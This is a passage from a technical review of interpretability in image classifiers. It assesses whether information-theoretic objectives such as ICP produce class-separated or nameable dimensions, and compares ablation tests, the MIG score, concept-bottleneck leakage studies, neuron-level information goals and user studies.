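The comparison should include control networks with similar accuracy and a similar number of active dimensions, because networks can differ in ways unrelated to the information terms. ICP is more accurate than ICP-ALL, for example, and a network that starts out more confident can lose more margin before it misclassifies an input. ICP may also use fewer dimensions, and removing five takes away half of the active dimensions in a network that uses ten but only a twentieth in one that uses a hundred.

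Adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, would be a bad way to match them. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that raising only the learning rate could increase the separation of classes, the sparsity of activity and the share of units one can prune. It would be safer to keep the learning rate fixed and choose checkpoints with similar accuracy, or to add a sparsity penalty to the control. One control should also have as much noise in its representation as ICP, because Zhou and colleagues found that dropout, another source of noise, spread class information over more units.

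Several seeds are needed to test whether the training method produces separation, rather than whether one network has it. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so at 93% accuracy the standard error for one class is about 0.8 percentage points. More images would reduce that error but would not show how much the result varies between networks.

The possible outcomes would bear on class separation as follows:

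| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| the target class loses much more than the others, and more than after random removal | supports class separation |
| the same holds, but equally in the matched controls | supports class separation, but not as an effect of the information terms |
| all classes lose about the same amount, and more than after random removal | refutes class separation; the dimensions are shared |
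| removal by weight does no more damage than random removal, but removal by contribution does | refutes the use of the heatmap as a guide |
| no removal of a few dimensions does much damage | inconclusive; the dimensions may duplicate one another, so larger sets are needed |

Even the first outcome would show only which dimensions the classifier uses for a class. A suppressor that carries no class information could produce it, and a person might still be unable to say what the dimensions represent.

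Hu and colleagues' own claim needs a different version of the test. For z and y separately, this test would measure the fewest dimensions that keep accuracy within, say, one point of its original value, and how many must be removed before accuracy collapses. ICP already trains a classifier on each part alone, and using those classifiers would prevent one part from compensating for damage to the other. If Hu and colleagues are right, both numbers should be small for z and large for y, and the two halves of ICP-ALL should differ much less. If a few dimensions of y were also enough to preserve accuracy, the many moderately dark cells on the right of the heatmap would indicate that dimensions duplicate each other's information, not that classification requires many of them.

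## Direct measurements and tests with people

Ablation can show that a classifier needs a certain dimension to recognise cats, but that dimension might respond to fur, to sofas or to nothing a person could name. To find out, researchers have to compare the dimension with something outside the network, such as labelled factors, object parts, named concepts or people's judgements. Several groups have done this for networks trained with information-based objectives. Hu and colleagues did too, but for a different ICP model from the classifier in the heatmap.

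### ICP's score on labelled factors

The mutual information gap (MIG) requires images whose underlying factors are known, such as computer-generated shapes with recorded positions and sizes. For each factor v, the gap is

gap(v) = [I(best dimension; v) − I(second-best dimension; v)] / H(v)

MIG is the average gap over all factors. Suppose position takes four equally likely values and size takes two, independently of each other:

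| | Information about position | Information about size |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1: exact position | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Dimension 2: left or right half | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Dimension 3: size | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Gap | (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 | (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 |

The MIG is 0.75. A high score means that each factor is concentrated in one dimension, but that dimension may also encode other factors. If dimension 1 encoded both position and size and the other two dimensions were constant, the score would be 1. MIG is therefore closer to a measure of compactness than of class separation. The gap is also zero for the sine-and-cosine code for orientation that Ridgeway and Mozer defended, because both dimensions carry equal information about the angle.

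The version of ICP that reconstructs images scored 0.48 on dSprites, the set of 2D shapes, and 0.73 on 3D Faces. The best competing method listed, a refinement of the β-VAE called β-TCVAE, scored 0.38 and 0.62. Hu and colleagues treated the three types of shape and the 50 facial identities as noise, so the scores leave out the factors that most resemble class labels.

Reconstruction also changes the objective. The target t is now the image x itself, so I(z,t) becomes I(z,x), which ICP then both rewards and penalises. Collecting the terms gives

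I(r,x) + (1 + α)I(y,x) + (1 − β)I(z,x) − γI(z,y)

If β is below 1, the reconstruction model's exact objective rewards z for holding information about the image. The surrogates for its two terms, a reconstruction error and a KL penalty, don't cancel as neatly as the exact terms do. But the classifier's objective rewards z only for information about the label, so a good score for the reconstruction model is only weak evidence about the classifier.

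Hu and colleagues varied one dimension of the representation at a time and showed how the reconstructed image changed. Some dimensions controlled the rotation of a shape, the width of a face or the presence of a goatee. The researchers picked these dimensions by hand because their meaning was recognisable, so the images show that some dimensions can be named but don't show how many.

One could calculate MIG for the classifier by treating each of the ten classes as a yes-or-no factor, such as "is it a cat?" Ten perfect detectors, one per class, would score 0.97. However, if z and y each contained a perfect cat detector, the gap for cat would be zero. ICP trains both parts to identify the class, so its classifier could get a low score even if every dimension responded to only one class.

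### Giving each filter a part or a class

Mutual information can favour individual units if the objective applies it to one unit at a time and specifies what the information should be about. Zhang, Wu and Zhu did this in 2018 for convolutional filters. A filter checks the whole image for one pattern and outputs a feature map, a grid showing where it found the pattern. Their loss raises the mutual information between a filter's feature maps and a set of templates, most of which peak at one position. This encourages the filter to respond in one place per image, as a detector of a single object part would. Mixing two filters generally weakens the match with the templates, so this loss, unlike ICP's terms, favours some axes over others.

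Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PICNN* that the filters in this approach can only represent parts in ball-like areas, and that researchers still need a separate method to find out which part each filter detects.

Liang and colleagues (2020) instead tied filters to classes, using a learned table of gates that links each class to a few filters. They also proposed a score that takes each filter's highest mutual information with any single class and averages it over all filters. On CIFAR-10, a perfect cat detector would score 0.47 bits and a filter that is active for five of the ten classes only 0.11 bits, so specialised filters score higher. However, a network whose filters were all perfect cat detectors would also get the maximum score.

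Guo and colleagues extended this idea with a network that learns the probability that each filter belongs to each class. During training, the network makes two predictions for every image, one from all filters and one from only the filters assigned to a single class, with a loss on each. When they used the true label to choose that class, the network could infer the answer from which filters were kept, and the second loss quickly fell to zero. They therefore draw the class at random from the network's first prediction.

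They compared three networks with the ResNet-18 design on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Accuracy with all filters | With only the class's own filters | Without the class's own filters | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% | 0.191 |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 83.0% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 0.132 |
| PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 0.243 |

PICNN's filters are clearly specialised, since accuracy drops to 33.3% without the class's own filters. The comparison with the ordinary network is not entirely fair, because Guo and colleagues assigned that network's filters to classes at random. It might have done better if they had picked the filters that respond most to each class. PICNN's lead is smaller on the mutual information score, which doesn't depend on the assignment. The two measures of specialisation can disagree, since Liang and colleagues' method scored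 lower than the ordinary network on mutual information, although removing a class's filters did far more damage.

PICNN lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points on the datasets with six or ten classes, and sometimes raised it. Accuracy fell more with more classes, from 75.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.9% to 55.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The mutual information score on CIFAR-100 was only 0.026, but even a perfect detector for one of 100 classes would carry only 0.08 bits, so scores for different numbers of classes aren't comparable.

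All of these results concern class separation. A filter that PICNN assigns to "horse" may respond to manes, legs or the grass horses usually stand on, and we can't tell which from the class label.

### How named concepts leak information

Concept bottleneck models deal with nameability by fixing the names in advance. They predict a list of concepts, such as "black wings", and then predict the class from those concept predictions. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as the classes, but a person can then inspect the concept predictions for an image, correct them and see how the class prediction changes.

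The concept predictions can still contain information that their names don't cover. Take the four classes cat, dog, ship and truck, and the concept "fur":

| | cat | dog | ship | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label for fur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's score for fur | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Rounding the fur score gives the right answer for every class, so the concept accuracy is 100%. The true fur label carries 1 bit about the class, but the score carries 2 bits because it also separates cats from dogs and ships from trucks. The extra bit is called leakage, and it misleads a reader who takes 0.9 and 0.8 to be the probabilities that fur is present. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) emphasises this problem. A concept's score can also leak information about other concepts.

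Measuring leakage tests information constraints more directly than ICP's heatmap does. Concept labels define what each dimension should represent, so researchers can measure how much other information it contains.

### Whether an information bottleneck reduces leakage

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on the information that the concept predictions carry about the image. They tried two versions on six kinds of concept model. One estimates this information explicitly, and the other uses simpler entropy terms instead. They measured leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score, which rises when the learned concepts reveal more about one another than their true labels do.

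These are some of the scores on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, where lower is better:

| Concept model | No penalty | Entropy version | Explicit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no concepts, trained separately from the classifier | 3.77 | 3.58 | 3.69 |
| yes/no concepts, trained jointly | 4.31 | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| continuous concepts, trained jointly | 4.69 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| IntCEM, with a longer vector for each concept | 8.74 | 6.15 | 6.07 |

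Leakage fell substantially in five of the six kinds of model. In the other, shown in the first row, the change was well within the variation between runs. The penalty also raised class accuracy on CUB in every case, for example from 70.8% to 72.7% for the jointly trained model with continuous concepts. The gains were less consistent on AwA2, a dataset of animals, where some models lost up to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy.

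It is much less clear that compression caused the improvement. Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in their networks and found that some ordinary concept models had compressed the image more than the penalised ones. They suggest that the ordinary models compress indiscriminately and lose useful information, while the penalised ones keep what matters for the class. That may be right, but then the amount of compression can't explain the lower leakage. They also tried six penalty strengths and found no clear pattern.

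It is also unclear how much the entropy term itself reduces leakage in the entropy version. The loss combines the entropy of the concepts with the usual loss for predicting them, and multiplies both by 1 − β. Training was unstable until Galliamov and colleagues stopped the entropy term from influencing the layers that encode the image. Those layers are therefore trained with the ordinary loss, but with a smaller weight on the concepts, which is half the usual weight at their setting of β = 0.5. This version reduced leakage about as much as the explicit one did. Training an ordinary model with half the weight on its concept loss would help show whether the smaller weight explains the reduction.

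Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise something more specific. For the dimension r_j that represents concept c_j, they minimise I(r_j; x | c_j), the information about the image that the concept label doesn't already provide. Their surrogate is a KL divergence, as in ICP, but between the dimension's distribution for an image and a target that depends on the concept label. For yes/no concepts, the target mean is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With a standard deviation of 1 throughout, the penalty in nats is

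½ (mean of r_j − target)²

ICP's penalty has the same form but pulls every mean towards 0, whatever the image shows. For a dimension with a mean of 3, ICP's penalty is 6.5 bits, while the label-based penalty is zero if the concept is present and 26 bits if it is absent. The label-based penalty turns the information bottleneck into a regression of each dimension on its own label, which is why it can give dimensions a meaning that ICP's penalty can't.

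To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues set aside some labelled factors that weren't in the concept list. They then estimated what percentage of the uncertainty about those factors the representation removed, beyond what the concepts reveal. MPI3D and Shapes3D are sets of images generated from known factors:

| Dataset | Leakage: no penalty | Mild | Strict | Class accuracy: no penalty | Mild | Strict |
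|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

The strict penalty removed all the measured leakage on the two generated datasets, but accuracy collapsed because the chosen concepts carry almost no information about the class, which is the object's shape. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss is not a flaw, since the earlier accuracy depended on information outside the concepts.

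The results with the mild penalty on Shapes3D show that their measure can miss leakage. The measured leakage is only 2.5%, yet accuracy stays at 100%, compared with about 30% for models that predict the class from yes/no concepts alone. The representation must still contain plenty of information about shape, which the measure doesn't cover because shape is the class and not one of the factors they set aside.

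On CIFAR-10, the dataset in ICP's heatmap, even the strict penalty hardly reduced leakage. A language model had generated 143 attributes, of which 64 served as the concepts and the other 79 as the factors to remove. Those attributes all correlate with the classes, so it is difficult to remove them and still classify the image.

Almudévar and colleagues also report that Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score was less strongly correlated with leakage than the Oracle Impurity Score was. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlations with leakage had absolute values of 0.43 for the disentanglement score, which was not statistically significant, and 0.86 for the impurity score. The class-separation score for ICP's heatmap is based on the disentanglement score.

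*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels no longer describe them. This test doesn't require choosing extra factors. A model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should fall to chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The paper's own model, which represents dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage. A label-free concept model, whose classifier reads continuous concept scores, leaked strongly. Running this test on the two bottleneck methods above would show whether they prevent class information from passing through meaningless concepts.

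### Whether leakage makes a model less interpretable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against treating leakage as a defect, as most researchers on concept models do. Concept lists are rarely complete, so a model without leakage will often be inaccurate, and its concepts will still explain only part of what distinguishes the classes. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the component that a person changes when correcting a concept.

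The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed dimensions. An extra loss term trains the model to predict the class correctly when the true concept values replace its own. The model reached 73.3% class accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the first model's concepts also improved its class predictions.

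Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the classifier weights of the leaky and restricted models. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each class fell on the same concepts in both. The overlap was 4.5 between two restricted models trained with different random seeds, and 2.0 between the restricted model and a leaky model trained without the extra loss term. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the well-trained leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the restricted one.

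This inference has the same weakness as the ICP heatmap, because the concept scores lie between 0 and 1 but the 500 other dimensions are not restricted to that range. The gain of 26 percentage points must come from outside the 22 concepts. The response to corrections is stronger evidence, because it shows directly that changing a concept changes the prediction in a sensible way. It supports the claim that people can use the model's concepts, but not the claim that the concepts account for most of its decisions.

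### Neurons with their own information goals

*A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2023) gives every neuron its own information objective. Each neuron has two groups of inputs, one for the data and one for context, such as the label. The experimenter uses partial information decomposition to choose how strongly to reward unique, redundant and synergistic information from the two groups.

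The MNIST experiment used ten neurons, each of which received the image and a yes/no label for one digit, such as "is it a 7?". The objective mainly rewarded redundancy between the image and the label, so each neuron learned to detect its own digit. The network reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression. The neurons separate the classes because each received a different label, and logistic regression learns similar single-digit detectors in the same way.

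A second experiment without labels is better evidence for what information objectives can do. The images contained up to eight horizontal bars, each present or absent at random. Each of eight neurons had to maximise the information it took from the image that the other neurons didn't already provide. In almost all cases, each neuron learned a different bar. So an information objective can produce dimensions with one clear meaning if it applies to single neurons and compares each one with the others.

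Even here, the goal alone doesn't make each neuron represent one bar. One neuron could encode whether exactly one of the first two bars is present, while the others each encode one of bars 2 to 8. Every neuron would still provide a full bit that the others lack. Makkeh and colleagues' neurons can't learn this code because each neuron's output depends on a weighted sum of the pixels. The result therefore depends partly on a restriction on the network, as it does with the independent noise in the β-VAE.

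In *What should a neuron aim for?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) added a third group of inputs, which come from other neurons in the same layer. This lets a neuron pick up label information that its neighbours don't yet have. With 2,000 hidden neurons, the network reached 97.5% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.0% when the same network was trained in the standard way. On CIFAR-10, a network with 100 hidden neurons reached 42.5%, slightly better than standard training but less than half the accuracy of ICP.

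When Schneider and colleagues searched for the goals that gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, the most important ones favoured redundancy between neurons over uniqueness. This is the opposite of ICP's independence penalty, although a small network without convolutions may need more redundancy than a VGG. They use "interpretable" to mean that one can read off what kind of information a neuron is trained to pass on, which they distinguish from explaining how the network solves a particular task.

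### What people could tell from the explanations

*InfoDisent* tested its explanations on people. Its method keeps a trained image network fixed and replaces only the final stages. It first rotates the channels, which are the feature maps that the last layer produces. An ordinary classifier could absorb this rotation into its weights, but *InfoDisent* keeps only the highest positive and the most negative value in each channel, so the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, a channel with values 3, 0, −1 and 0 becomes 3 − 1 = 2. Training can therefore search for a rotation that makes a few strong, localised responses sufficient.

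This step limits information by discarding most of the values. The paper calls it an information bottleneck, but the method doesn't estimate or penalise mutual information. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by between 0.1 and 2 percentage points for three transformer networks, and several smaller networks became slightly more accurate on pictures of birds and cars.

To explain a decision, the method selects the five channels that contributed most and shows the training images that activate each of them most strongly. Two online studies tested these explanations, with 60 participants for each dataset and 20 questions per participant. In one study, participants saw an image with an explanation and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. The table gives the percentage of predictions they judged correctly, with results for two other methods from an earlier study:

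| Explanation | Dataset | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InfoDisent* | birds | 81% | 43% |
| ProtoPNet | birds | 73% | 46% |
| Grad-CAM | birds | 72% | 33% |
| *InfoDisent* | ImageNet | 60% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 71% | 45% |

Participants who saw explanations of bird classifications from *InfoDisent* accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. On ImageNet, participants who saw its explanations were less trusting than those who saw Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that influenced a decision. But they were no better overall at judging whether predictions were right. Both groups would judge about 58% correctly if right and wrong predictions were equally common.

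In the other study, participants saw explanations for the model's two leading classes and had to work out which class it had chosen. They were right 59% of the time on ImageNet and 65% on birds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they were still wrong more than a third of the time. Earlier studies of other methods on birds found accuracies between 52% and 68%.

Neither study included the same network without the rotation and the sparse pooling, so the results do not show how much of the benefit to participants came from these changes and how much came from seeing example images. The studies test whether explanations are useful but not whether dimensions are nameable, because participants did not have to name what a channel represents.

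### Sparsity, supervision or mutual information

The clearest gains come from supervising individual units. PICNN assigns filters to classes, Almudévar and colleagues pull each dimension towards its own concept label, and Makkeh and colleagues give each digit neuron a single label. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that giving a unit a fixed role can be enough to align it with a concept, even in an otherwise ordinary network. During training, true concept values sometimes replaced the outputs of selected neurons. Those neurons learned to predict the concepts even though no loss term trained them to, with an average score of 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

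Sparsity is a better explanation for compactness. *Take 5* limits each class to five features, and *InfoDisent* found that its classifier needed far fewer channels than an ordinary ResNet-34 to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class's logit. Neither result depends on a mutual-information term. Sparsity also takes less work than supervision because it doesn't need concept labels, but people still have to work out what the few remaining features mean.

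Mutual information helps interpretability when the objective specifies which part of the representation carries the information and what the information is about. The template-based loss does this for single filters, and the bars experiment does it for single neurons. ICP's terms apply to whole parts of the representation, and only the label terms specify what the information should be about. This evidence gives little reason to expect ICP's objective to produce nameable dimensions, though the KL penalty on z may well make z more compact.

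An experiment with people could separate these explanations. Researchers would train four networks, one for each combination of using or omitting ICP's information terms and a sparse final layer, and explain their decisions in the same format. Participants would then guess which of two classes each network had chosen. In the *InfoDisent* study on birds, participants' scores had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If scores varied as much here, 60 people per network would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 7 points between two networks. Smaller differences would need larger groups, and each network would need several training runs so that the result did not depend on one random seed.
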